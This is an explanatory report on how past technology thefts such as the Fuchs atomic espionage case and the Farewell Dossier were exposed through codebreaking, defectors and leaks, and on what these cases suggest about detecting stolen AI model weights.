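# How past technology thefts were exposed by defectors, spies, codebreaking and leaks, and what this implies for stolen AI model weights

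## Why evidence of a theft often lies with the thief

Technology espionage is the secret taking of technical knowledge from its developer by or for a foreign state. States have targeted weapon designs, factory processes, chips and software, and have stolen from allies as well as enemies. In 1996 Louis Freeh, then director of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), testified that the bureau was investigating suspected economic espionage by people or organisations from 23 countries. The figure comes from the House Judiciary Committee's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996), a report on the bill to make stealing trade secrets a federal crime.

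Each case involves three parties. The collecting service is the intelligence organisation that steals technology for its state. The owner is the company, laboratory or programme it steals from. The third party is the owner's government, which may learn of a theft years before the owner does and may choose to keep quiet. In a number of the best-documented cases, the proof came from the collecting service's own messages, files or staff. This is because copying a secret leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing.

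### Copying leaves nothing missing

US law was slow to cover theft by copying. Federal prosecutors had relied mainly on a 1930s statute against moving stolen "goods, wares, or merchandise" across state lines, and in 1991 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Brown* that the goods had to be physical. The House Judiciary Committee wanted a new law that also covered duplication, where the original "never leaves the control of the rightful owner". It gave the example of a computer diskette holding hundreds of pages, carried out of the building in a coat pocket.

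Hardware is different because obtaining it can leave evidence outside the thief's control, such as a sale or a shipment. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council during the Cold War, recalled in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that Soviet intelligence tried to obtain an embargoed computer through a dummy company. The Department of Commerce found out, and officials intercepted the shipping container and replaced the computer with sandbags. A spy who photographs a drawing leaves the original in place and creates no sale or shipment to discover.

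Copying can still leave traces. A document register shows who signed out a file, and a computer log may show who opened it or how much data left the network. These traces mostly establish access and seldom show where the copy ended up or whether anyone used it. A spy with a legitimate reason to open the file also produces the same log entries as an honest colleague.

A victim who discovers an intrusion may still not know what was taken. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers hid a back door in the updates of a widely used software product. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a security researcher at the US research organisation RAND, said the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. Investigators worked out which networks the attackers had entered, but what they copied is still not fully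 known. Victims know more than the public does because, as Nevo pointed out, governments classify such losses and companies play them down.

### What model weights are

The newest kind of secret in this report is a file of numbers called model weights. A current AI model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds with. Training sets them by running the network over huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting each number slightly until the outputs improve. RAND (2024) uses "model weights" for all the parameters that a model learns in training.

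Weights cost far more to produce than to use, which makes a copy worth stealing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to have a model process a thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024. To use a stolen copy, the thief needs suitable hardware and software and must know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which RAND thought a thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

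The developer cannot see how the stolen copy is used. A developer that offers its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask it. As Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, that monitoring does not matter to someone who runs the model independently, and further training can remove the restrictions the developer trained in. An aircraft designer might at least see a familiar-looking wing on a rival's plane, but a foreign government can run stolen weights on its own computers without outsiders ever seeing them.

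The owner of a model may, however, have a better chance of catching the copying than the owner of a blueprint had. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, and RAND argued that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent than the theft of a small document. But a model owner who misses the copying is in the same position as the blueprint owner, or a worse one.

### How a stolen item travels

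A large intelligence service that collects technology usually steals to order, which creates paperwork. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), published by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, is probably the fullest description of such a system that a victim's government has released. It covers only the Soviet Union in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and it was meant partly to win support for tighter controls. Still, any service that steals technology for someone else has to find out what that customer wants, obtain it and hand it over.

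Engineers in industry or the armed forces request technology they cannot build or buy. In the early 1980s, for example, the Soviet electronics ministry requested a sample of an American machine for testing memory chips, made by Fairchild/Xincom, and its documents. A central commission approved such requests, set money aside and assigned collectors. According to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology; A Forecasting Methodology*, the commission ranked requests by how badly a particular development programme needed the item and by how many programmes could use it. Some requests named the firm that held the technology, or even the person.

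A list of requests is therefore a list of targets, drawn up by designers and officials who know what their side lacks. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that Soviet collectors satisfied roughly one request in three each year, so an owner who finds its product on the list knows that someone intended to get it, but still has to find out whether they did.

**Collection.** An officer of the service, an agent inside the target, a friendly foreign service or a front company obtains the item. For the chip tester, the commission assigned this job to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB, the main Soviet civilian intelligence service. This step creates messages between officers abroad and headquarters, agent files and payment records. The agent, the officer who runs the agent and perhaps a courier know the most about a single theft. Their records usually hide the agent behind a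 cover name, which the service uses in place of the agent's real name. Someone who obtains the records may therefore learn that a theft took place, and even what the agent copied, without learning who the agent was.

**Evaluation.** Headquarters registers the material and sends it to specialists, who judge whether it is genuine and useful. In the Soviet case, a state committee for science and technology processed the material centrally. An evaluator may never meet an agent, but he sees the product of many operations side by side, so he can tell an outsider more about the extent of the theft than almost any single spy could.

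**Distribution and use.** The stolen material then goes to design bureaus, laboratories and factories, where engineers know how they used it even if they don't know how it reached them. Soviet engineers copied the design concepts of the Fairchild/Xincom tester and, by the Pentagon's account, saved several hundred man-years of work.

The finished product can also reveal a theft, though less reliably than one might expect. The Soviet KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A and even kept the core of the American part number. This is excellent evidence of copying but poor evidence of espionage, since engineers can reverse-engineer a chip they bought openly.

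Soviet ministries evaluated the material they received and told the commission what it was worth, and the commission told the leadership. A yearly report gave the number of documents and samples, the requests satisfied and the roubles saved. It went to the top of the government and the Communist Party, with copies to the headquarters of the collecting organisations, and each copy was another chance of a leak.

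These reports can contain facts that the technology's owner could not supply. Soviet industry estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved it about five years in developing radars for its own aircraft, a figure that American records would not have contained. The estimate warrants some caution, because people who justify their budgets by what they steal have a motive to exaggerate. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but judged these estimates conservative.

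### How the evidence gets out

The records and people along this path have reached the victim's side in several ways. Codebreakers have read a service's secret messages, as American and British codebreakers did with Soviet cables in the Venona programme. Sources in place, who secretly report on an organisation while still working in it, have passed out its current files. Defectors, who leave a state or its service and tell another state what they know, have brought out notes or copies from an archive, and some archives have outlasted the state that kept them. Other defectors and informants have supplied only a lead, which is information that points to a theft or a thief but does not yet prove either. Files have also come out of the thief's computers through a leak or an intrusion by another service.

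Intelligence services sort this material by how they obtain it. The International Spy Museum's public glossary, *Language of Espionage*, defines human intelligence as intelligence from human sources. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted signals, which here means communications, including encrypted messages that are decoded later. Venona was signals intelligence, although people often tell it as a spy story. A codebreaker reads the spying service's own words, usually with gaps and cover names. A human source can explain what the words mean, but can also misremember, embellish or lie. Computer files don't fit neatly into either category, since a leak tends to begin with a person and an intrusion copies stored records rather than intercepting messages in transit.

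Some human sources are walk-ins, who offer information to an intelligence service unasked. A walk-in may then defect, or may go back to work and become a source in place. The KGB engineer Vladimir Vetrov gave France thousands of documents on Soviet technology theft. Weiss called him a "defector in place", but he stayed in the KGB while supplying the documents, so he was a source in place as the term is used here.

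"Mole" is the word most likely to mislead. It can mean a spy inside the victim, such as Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb research to the Soviet Union while working on the bomb. It can also mean a source inside the thief's service, such as Vetrov, who exposed many thefts. The word fits both men because it is used from the point of view of the organisation betrayed. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary edited by the retired US Army colonel Mark Reagan, includes a definition of a mole hunt as a search in "one's own service". The Spy Museum's narrower definition covers only an agent who takes a job in an intelligence agency to penetrate it, which would exclude both men.

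### Five dates instead of one

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a turbine maker copies the recipe for a heat-resistant coating and gives it to a foreign service. Four years later, her government decrypts a message that lists the recipe among material from an agent with the cover name HERON. The government needs a defector's recollections to connect HERON with the engineer. It then warns the company but keeps the decrypted message secret for another 13 years.

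| Date | What has to happen | Invented case | Years since the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief copies or takes the technology | 2001 | 0 |
| First knowledge | The victim's government learns that the theft took place | 2005 | 4 |
| Identification | Investigators establish who the thief is | 2009 | 8 |
| Notice | Somebody tells the owner | 2010 | 9 |
| Publication | The public learns of the theft | 2023 | 22 |

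Four, eight, nine and 22 years are all defensible answers to how long this theft took to discover. The company's lawyers would say nine, and a historian working from newspapers would say 22. The exposure lag is the time from the theft until the victim's government first learns of it, which in this case is four years. The delays to identification, notice and publication need separate counts. The gap between 2010 and 2023 resulted from source protection, the practice of withholding information or limiting its use to keep secret how it was obtained.

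Real cases do not always fit the table. An owner may discover a theft itself and inform the government, which reverses the table's order. In some cases the thief is never identified or the owner is never notified. Many spies copy material for years, so the theft has no single date and the lag depends on which document is counted.

First knowledge is the hardest of the five to determine, because suspicion often comes earlier and looks like knowledge in hindsight. Weiss and a few colleagues suspected in the early 1970s that Moscow had a plan to collect Western technology, but officials told them there was no evidence. The documents arrived in 1981. The lag runs until the government holds evidence of the theft itself, since counting from the suspicion would credit it with knowing something it had refused to believe. Publication came later still. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology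 Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, a press report, describes the Pentagon's 1985 paper as the first official description of the organisation behind the collecting. The paper attributed its details to information that the United States and its allies had obtained "directly", and did not elaborate.

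## Decrypted messages: Venona and Klaus Fuchs

Venona began as an American project in 1943. Britain joined later, and the project ran until 1980. Its best-known success was exposing the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs.

Soviet intelligence officers in the United States sent bulky documents home by diplomatic pouch but cabled important messages over commercial telegraph lines. The US Army had collected copies of these cables since 1939, according to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a volume of history and documents from two American intelligence agencies. Serious work on them began only in February 1943, when Gene Grabeel, a former schoolteacher, started sorting them at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. Colonel Carter Clarke, who ordered the work, seems to have worried mainly that Moscow would make a separate peace with Germany, and he was not looking for stolen technology.

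The cables belonged to five systems. One carried trade messages, mostly about American war supplies for the Soviet Union, which made up more than half of the cables. The other four served Soviet diplomats, the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and naval intelligence. The KGB had other names in the 1940s, but histories of Venona generally use the later name. At first the analysts could tell the systems apart but didn't know who used which.

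### A codebook and a one-time pad

A Soviet code clerk encrypted each message in two steps. He first used a codebook to replace its words and phrases with four-digit numbers. He then added random digits from a page of a one-time pad to those numbers. Only the sender and the receiver were supposed to have that page, and they were supposed to use it for only one message. The receiver subtracted the same digits and looked up the resulting numbers in his own codebook.

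The clerk added each digit separately and did not carry, so 8 plus 6 gave 4. In this invented example, two clerks have by mistake received the same pad page:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "meeting" | "factory" |
| Code group from the codebook | 4182 | 7035 |
| Digits from the pad | 3861 | 3861 |
| Group in the telegram | 7943 | 0896 |

Someone who intercepts only message A sees 7943. The code group could be 4182, if the pad digits were 3861, or 7035, if they were 0918. Each of the 10,000 possible code groups has exactly one set of pad digits that produces 7943, and since the pad is random, every set is equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore learns nothing about the word from the telegram, however much computing power he has.

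Message B makes it possible to remove the pad. Subtracting the enciphered group 0896 from 7943, again digit by digit and without borrowing, gives 7157. Subtracting the code group 7035 from 4182 also gives 7157. Both telegrams used the same pad digits, so the subtraction cancels them and leaves the difference between the two code groups.

The codebreaker still has to identify the two code groups. Suppose he knows that 7035 is a common group and guesses that message B contains it. Adding it to 7157 gives 4182, which he has also seen before. A wrong guess of 2260 would have given 9317, which he has never seen. One match could be luck, but a pad page covered dozens of code groups, so he can check whether the neighbouring groups produce matches too. If the guess holds, he can subtract 4182 from 7943 to recover the pad digits, 3861, though he does not yet know that 4182 means "meeting".

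### Thirty-five thousand duplicate pages

In early 1942 the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages and bound them into separate pads. Cecil Phillips, an American codebreaker, wrote in Benson and Warner's volume that the reason was unknown. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short official overview, attributes the duplication to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow. Hatch's *Venona* (2022) explains that the centre distributed the duplicates so that none of its own users would notice. The duplicate pages often had different page numbers as well.

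Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found the first signs of duplication in the trade messages in autumn 1943. Many of his colleagues' doubts were reasonable, because each page had only one duplicate and experts believed two messages on the same page were too few to solve. Hallock and the others kept going and invented new techniques.

The analysts broke into the KGB's system in November 1944. Since May of that year, KGB clerks had used a new signal to show the receiver where on the pad a message started. Genevieve Feinstein, another codebreaker, worked out that this signal was a group of digits from the pad, sent unencrypted. If the same group appeared in the right place in two telegrams, both clerks had probably used the same page. The analysts soon found hundreds of KGB pages whose duplicates had gone to Soviet trade officials, so a cable about a cargo of war supplies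 could help them read a cable about a spy.

### Rebuilding the codebook

Once the analysts had removed the pad digits, they had code groups whose meanings they didn't know. Meredith Gardner, a linguist who had taught German and Spanish, took on the job of working them out. *The Venona Breakthrough*, part of an internal history by the National Security Agency, which inherited the project, traces his progress through the unit's logs. In mid-1946 the analysts had recovered about 2,000 code groups, half of them doubtful, but had worked out meanings for only about 20. By late November they had meanings for about 200 of the 10,000 groups in the codebook.

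Gardner started with the English words in the messages. The codebook was Russian, so clerks had to spell out English names and quotations in pieces, using a special table of code groups. In July he recovered fragments of his first phrase, which he read as "Defense will not win wars". On 13 December he broke the spelling table using a message about the 1944 presidential election that the KGB had sent partly in English. A week later he read the end of a message from December 1944 that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb, including Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller. Within a few years he and his colleagues had worked out the meanings of more than 8,400 code groups.

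In spring 1947 Gardner partly read two more messages, which quoted secret War Department documents on troop numbers and deployments. An Army intelligence officer then found copies of the documents in American files, which confirmed that the Soviets had genuine text.

Whether Gardner had a captured codebook to help him is still disputed. The NSA insists in its published history, *The Venona Story*, that the breakthroughs came from analysis alone. Finnish troops had captured a partly burned KGB codebook in 1941, and American soldiers found a photocopy in Germany in 1945, but by this account analysts recognised its value only in 1953, and then for an older set of messages. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, remembered a burned codebook in his office that had been "immensely helpful". Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, a long review by an independent researcher, quotes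 Lamphere's memoir and questions the official denial. According to the NSA's internal history, the book came from a different Soviet system, and Gardner used it to learn the KGB's vocabulary.

Gardner had another source of help from 1948. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, Lamphere gave him Russian commercial messages from 1944, which led to major progress. Coldspur's summary of Lamphere's memoir says that FBI agents in New York had photographed these texts. They came too late to explain the messages Gardner read in 1946, but they weaken the claim that the codebreaking was done entirely by analysis.

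### How much the codebreakers read

Venona produced about 3,000 translations, many with large gaps. The NSA's published history gives two success rates that writers often quote, 49 percent of messages for 1944 and 1.5 percent for 1945. These rates are for different offices, so they are not evidence that success collapsed between the two years.

| Messages | Year | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| KGB New York to Moscow | 1942 | 1.8% (23 of nearly 1,300) |
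| KGB New York to Moscow | 1943 | 15% (over 200 of just over 1,300) |
| KGB New York to Moscow | 1944 | 49% |
| KGB Washington to Moscow | 1945 | 1.5% (36 messages) |
| Naval intelligence, Washington, both directions | 1943 | About 50% |

The New York figures rise mainly because later messages were easier to decrypt, which has little to do with what the KGB was stealing. Few of the 1942 messages used duplicate pages, and most messages from 1942 and 1943 also used an older codebook that was harder to reconstruct. The analysts could read naval intelligence messages only from 1943.

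Important secrets were no more likely to come to light than trivial ones. The analysts read about 50 of the GRU's several thousand Washington messages, which dealt with routine matters such as official visits to defence factories. The GRU had another cipher system there, presumably for espionage, which nobody ever broke. Other sources confirm that the KGB in San Francisco was spying on the bomb project in 1942 and 1943, but the readable messages from there contain almost nothing obvious about it. But six of the 36 readable KGB messages from Washington in 1945 concerned Donald Maclean, a senior British diplomat spying for Moscow. All 36 came from brief periods in March and June, so the analysts were lucky to find him.

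Even a readable message rarely contained the stolen material. In one, the New York office told Moscow that it had 56 rolls of film from a single agent and would send them by courier. The analysts could tell from the message that a large theft had taken place, but they did not have the pictures.

Investigators also could not assume that everyone named in the messages was a spy. The KGB gave cover names to many people who had never spied for it, including President Roosevelt, who was KAPITAN. Benson (1995) opened the NSA's internal history by warning that the appearance of a name was not "certain proof" of secret work for the Soviets.

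### The hunt for CHARLES

Fuchs had joined the Communist Party in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he began working on the secret British nuclear weapons programme, and late that year he offered its research to the Soviets through an exiled German communist. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account of the case by the British security service MI5, he regularly met a GRU agent in Banbury, near Oxford, to hand over documents. In 1943 he moved to the United States to join the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. There he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb, and passed detailed notes to a courier.

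Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 for a senior post at Harwell, the country's atomic research centre. MI5 investigated him and reviewed his record, including pre-war allegations of communist activity. It found nothing incriminating, and he went on spying. The allegations were evidence of his possible beliefs, but not that he had copied anything.

Western governments already knew from Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk who defected in Canada in 1945, that the Manhattan Project had leaked. The decrypted messages gave investigators a particular spy to look for. Between 1947 and 1949 the analysts read wartime messages about a scientist with the cover names REST and CHARLES, including reports on his meetings with his courier. In a message from April 1945, Moscow told New York that his information on the bomb was "of great value" and that he had given Moscow its first details of the electromagnetic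 method of separating uranium.

One message quoted a scientific paper by Fuchs. That was a strong clue but not proof, since a spy can pass on a colleague's work. MI5 says the British and American investigators narrowed their list to Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, another German-born physicist. To choose between them, the investigators had to compare details in the messages with each man's life and movements.

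Accounts differ on who identified Fuchs, and when. Benson and Warner credit the FBI and date the identification to September 1949. The NSA's published history puts it in the summer, while MI5 describes a joint effort and says it was intercepting Fuchs's post and telephone calls from July. Most likely, he was a leading suspect by July and the FBI was sure by September. None of these accounts establishes which country identified him first.

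The surveillance found nothing incriminating, and MI5 could not show the decrypted messages to a court because that would have revealed the codebreaking. The FBI had faced the same problem that spring with Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst and the first person it arrested on a lead from Venona. Lamphere had to testify that the FBI suspected her because of a "confidential informant". The need to keep Venona secret probably also protected Theodore Hall from prosecution. Hall was a second physicist who spied at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

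MI5 therefore needed Fuchs to confess. It chose William Skardon, a former police officer, to question him. Skardon had a convenient reason to talk to Fuchs because Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in communist East Germany, which was a security problem for a scientist at Harwell. Skardon used their conversations about the post to win Fuchs's trust. In December 1949 he told Fuchs that MI5 knew about the spying. Fuchs denied spying but confessed in January 1950. He pleaded guilty to breaking the Official Secrets Act and received the maximum sentence of 14 years.

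The messages had shown that a scientist was passing bomb research to the KGB, and had given enough detail to start a search. Wartime records, including the authorship of the quoted paper, connected that scientist to Fuchs. His confession gave prosecutors evidence they could use and revealed thefts that the messages might never have exposed. The NSA's published history lists messages about Fuchs from 1944 and 1945, but he admitted to Skardon that he had spied since 1942. His account was still incomplete. MI5 dates his first approach to late 1941 and says he refused to discuss parts of his spying. Investigators identified him between seven and eight years after he began.

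### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

Fuchs knew his American courier only as "Raymond", a man with some background in chemistry. Lamphere recalled that New York City alone had at least 50,000 chemists and that the description seemed to fit about two million American men. In May 1950 Lamphere travelled to London and showed Fuchs photographs of one suspect, a chemist called Harry Gold. On 22 May Fuchs identified Gold as Raymond, and the FBI arrested him in Philadelphia the same day.

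Gold confessed and led the FBI to David Greenglass, who had worked as a machinist at Los Alamos. Lamphere had suspected since February that an agent with the cover name CALIBRE was an enlisted soldier there. Greenglass confessed on 15 June and implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer. The FBI questioned Rosenberg the next day, but didn't match him until late June to LIBERAL, an agent in the decrypted messages who collected technical secrets.

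Gardner had read about LIBERAL three years earlier. His first report on cover names, in 1947, included a message saying that LIBERAL's wife was called Ethel, was 29 and had been married for about five years. In April 1948 he wrote that so much was known about LIBERAL that it should be possible to identify him.

A gap in another message may have misled the FBI. The surviving words seemed to describe LIBERAL, then code-named ANTENNA, as a 25-year-old who had taken a course at Cooper Union, a New York college, and worked at Western Electric. Analysts later realised that ANTENNA had written the description, and that it was about another man, Alfred Sarant.

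Gardner and Oliver Kirby, who ran the Russian section, both remembered that Army intelligence had named Rosenberg in 1948. Lamphere did not believe it, and the FBI still listed LIBERAL as unidentified on 23 June 1950. Army intelligence had made mistakes before. In August 1947 it suggested identities for six cover names and got all six wrong. It also thought Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, an agent who ran a spy ring in Washington, might be SERGEI, but he was ROBERT, the next name on the same list.

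In three years, the messages alone had not led the FBI to Rosenberg. After Fuchs identified Gold, the chain of confessions led to Rosenberg in less than a month. The messages then helped confirm what Greenglass had said.

### What Moscow learned and could not repair

The Soviets had an agent inside the project before Gardner read his first message. William Weisband, a Russian speaker who had reportedly worked for the KGB since 1934, joined the Russian section at Arlington Hall in 1945. Benson and Warner think his early reports were probably vague, but that by 1947 he could have told Moscow the Americans were reading KGB messages.

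Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also a Soviet agent, could tell Moscow much more, including which agents were in danger. From autumn 1949 he worked in Washington as a liaison officer and regularly received Venona translations. OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, says that Moscow learned of Venona from Philby in 1949. Given Weisband's position, Moscow probably knew earlier.

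Notes from a KGB file suggest that by late September 1949 Philby knew the investigators had matched CHARLES to Fuchs. In October, according to various accounts, Moscow began to alert American agents who had dealt with Fuchs. He was still in England when Skardon confronted him in December. The KGB had to be cautious, because a series of sudden escapes would have suggested to the investigators that they had a leak. But in May 1951, after the investigators had narrowed their list to Maclean, he fled to the Soviet Union with Guy Burgess, another British KGB agent.

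Venona also helped expose Weisband. Investigators matched one cover name to Amadeo Sabatini, who pointed them to Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker on the West Coast. In April 1950 York told the FBI that he had passed secrets to the KGB since the mid-1930s. He said Weisband had been his handler in 1941 and 1942 and had helped him buy a camera to photograph documents. Weisband's employers suspended him in May.

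Even if Moscow replaced its pads and changed its procedures, it could not take back the cables the US Army had already copied. Soviet clerks had used most of the duplicate pages between 1942 and 1944. By the time Weisband could have given a clear warning, they had sent almost all the messages the Americans would ever be able to read.

One Soviet precaution ended up helping the codebreakers. In spring 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an aide to Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. That May the KGB introduced a new starting signal, which Benson and Warner suspect was a cosmetic change meant to reassure worried superiors. Feinstein used this signal to find duplicate pages. The Soviets were also slow to replace the faulty pads, and Coldspur notes that messages between Moscow and Canberra remained vulnerable until 1948.

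In October 1948 the Soviet Union changed its encryption systems and radio procedures simultaneously. According to Coldspur, Western codebreakers could not read its current messages for years afterward, but the change did not protect messages it had already sent. Investigators identified Fuchs in 1949 from wartime telegrams, and NSA's chronology of the project lists hundreds of messages translated for the first time between 1960 and the project's closure in 1980.

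## A source inside the collecting service: the Farewell Dossier

In the 1970s the Venona codebreakers were still translating telegrams from the 1940s, so Washington could not learn from them what the KGB was stealing at the time. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer in Moscow, began to supply that information in 1981, when he gave France files from the office that helped to run Soviet technology theft. The French code-named him Farewell and called his material the Farewell Dossier.

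### Directorate T and Line X

The Soviet leadership reorganised its technology spying in 1970. It created Directorate T, a unit for scientific and technical collection, inside the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. The directorate's officers abroad, many of them posing as diplomats, formed Line X.

Line X worked from requests approved by the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials, VPK. Its members included the ministers in charge of aircraft, missiles and electronics, so the ministries that wanted stolen technology helped decide what to steal. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the VPK handled requests from 12 industries and had about half a billion roubles a year to spend on them, or roughly $1.4 billion. The radio ministry, for example, wanted technical documents on three models of the IBM 370 computer, none of them older than 1974, and the VPK gave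 the job to the KGB. The VPK also approved more than 200,000 roubles for research documents on American missile defence.

The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the State Committee for Science and Technology looked for open or legal routes, such as purchases and scientific agreements, and turned to the intelligence services when those failed.

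Vetrov had spied in Paris from 1965 to 1970. After a later posting to Canada, he returned to Moscow and worked at Directorate T's headquarters. Weiss described his job as evaluating the material that Line X sent home. *L'affaire Farewell selon le Colonel Patrick Ferrand* (2021), published by AASSDN, an association of French secret-service veterans, gives the account of the French officer who handled Vetrov in Moscow. The officer remembered the job slightly differently, saying that Vetrov prepared files for the senior officials who approved collecting operations. Either job would have let Vetrov see requests, results and officers' names together.

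Some intelligence professionals doubted that one man could have known so much, because the KGB kept each department's secrets from the others. Vetrov's handler replied that this separation failed in Vetrov's office, where top secret files were kept for several days before being returned to their safes. But the files did not name the Westerners who were spying for the KGB, so Vetrov could only help to describe them.

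### What Washington suspected

Weiss and his colleagues had started from behaviour they could observe. During détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s, Soviet delegations began touring American firms and laboratories. Weiss recalled that about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before they arrived to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip. The late request was legal and left the Defense Department no time to object.

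Soviet purchases also looked suspicious. In 1973 Moscow offered to buy 50 transport aircraft from Lockheed if the company would build and equip an aircraft-making city in the Soviet Union. It made Boeing a similar offer, and Weiss believed Moscow used the bidding to extract technical data. He also knew that Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets and that Soviet engineers had copied the American B-29 bomber and a Rolls-Royce jet engine.

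A few other officials shared his worries. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), an article in a journal for former American intelligence officers, describes how Helene Boatner telephoned Weiss about a visiting computer delegation and warned that her managers would fire her if they found out. With her help, Weiss gathered an informal group of about 30 specialists. This story probably comes from Weiss too, since Oleson took it from a magazine article that apparently drew on Weiss's unpublished memoir.

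The officials who decided what American intelligence should collect were not persuaded. They told Weiss that a grand design was "not usual Soviet practice", and that they had no evidence, no requirements and no sources. These answers were circular, because intelligence agencies look for what policymakers have asked about, and in the early 1970s nobody had asked about technology theft. The agencies therefore had few sources on it and could not produce the evidence that might have persuaded someone to ask. Only Weiss reports these conversations, but the CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), provided to a Senate committee, supports him on the main point. It describes the subject as having been "a secondary priority, at best" for the intelligence agencies.

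Weiss was right that the delegations served a central plan, but his evidence also fitted a more innocent explanation. A country that was behind in computers would send engineers to look at American ones, and would bargain for technical data, even if nobody had ordered a campaign of theft. The clues could not show who gave the orders, which secrets had been taken, who had taken them or whether Soviet engineers had used them. This was too little to warn a company that it had lost a particular design.

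"No evidence" was still too strong, because Washington knew of individual thefts, such as the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder air-to-air missile, and during Jimmy Carter's presidency the CIA reported that Western computers were ending up in the Soviet defence industry. CF2R's *La véritable portée de l'affaire Farewell* (2009), a sceptical essay by the director of a French intelligence research centre, argues that the West had known the aims of Soviet technical espionage since 1961, when it learned them from the Soviet officer Oleg Penkovsky, and that Vetrov added useful detail.

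Sources partly disagree about what Vetrov added. His handler thought that Western governments learned more about how the theft was planned than about its scale. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) says the scale far exceeded anything Western leaders had imagined. The information about planning was clearly new. The scale may have surprised Washington more than Paris, because American agencies had paid the subject so little attention.

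### From Moscow to Ottawa

Vetrov avoided France's foreign intelligence service because he believed the KGB had penetrated it. According to Oleson, he contacted Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the French electronics company Thomson-CSF, who had helped him cover up a drunken car accident in Paris in 1970. Prévost had connections to the DST, France's domestic counter-intelligence service.

The DST had no network in Moscow, so it relied on Thomson-CSF's local representative, and then on a military attaché and his wife, according to CF2R. Vetrov exchanged shopping baskets with the wife in a Moscow market. He had handed over the first documents in March 1981, according to AASSDN's *Farewell* (2021), a notice for a book by people involved in the case. The Americans later provided camera technology. Oleson adds that the CIA helped the French watch for KGB surveillance, but Vetrov's handler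 denied that the agency took any part in running him in Moscow.

DST officers worried for a long time that the KGB was feeding them false documents. Vetrov's handler pointed out that such a deception would have required the KGB to sacrifice its own networks, and he could not think of anything it could gain that would justify losing them. The Venona analysts had hardly needed to worry about deception, since Soviet clerks did not expect anyone else to read their telegrams.

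In May 1981 François Mitterrand became president of France and brought communists into his government, which alarmed the Americans. That July, at a summit in Ottawa, he told President Reagan privately about Vetrov and offered him the documents. The material went to the CIA through Vice President George Bush. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that only a few officials were allowed to read it, because Vetrov was still supplying more.

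France therefore had evidence of the programme about four months before the United States did. The handler estimated that 70 percent of the information concerned the United States, so for most of the owners the relevant date is when the United States got the evidence.

### What the documents contained

Accounts differ on how much Vetrov supplied. AASSDN's *Quelles conséquences géopolitiques de l'affaire Farewell ?* (2021), a report on a 2012 conference in Paris, gives a lower count of documents than Vetrov's handler does, even though the handler helped organise the conference.

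| What the account counts | Number | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4,000 | Weiss |
| Documents | Nearly 4,000 | AASSDN (handler) |
| Documents | Nearly 3,000 | CF2R; AASSDN (conference) |
| Pages | About 4,000 | Oleson |
| Line X officers | More than 200 | Weiss |
| Line X officers | 222 | AASSDN (handler) |
| Line X officers | 250 | Oleson |
| Members of all Soviet services | More than 400 | CF2R |
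| Leads to agents recruited by Line X | More than 100 | Weiss |

A mix-up between documents and pages may explain part of the difference. A count of 2,997 also circulates, which fits the two lower French figures, though neither of those accounts gives an exact number. The evidence only narrows the total to between 3,000 and 4,000 documents. The counts of officers agree better than they seem to, because CF2R's figure includes officers outside Line X.

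Weiss also wrote that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests. The Pentagon estimated that collectors met about one-third of all VPK requests each year. The two figures may be compatible, since unfilled requests stayed open. If collectors met a third of the open requests every year, they would have met about 70 percent of any one year's requests after three years. Alternatively, Weiss may have been thinking of a different Pentagon figure, that intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the requests that collectors met. Nothing else supports his figure.

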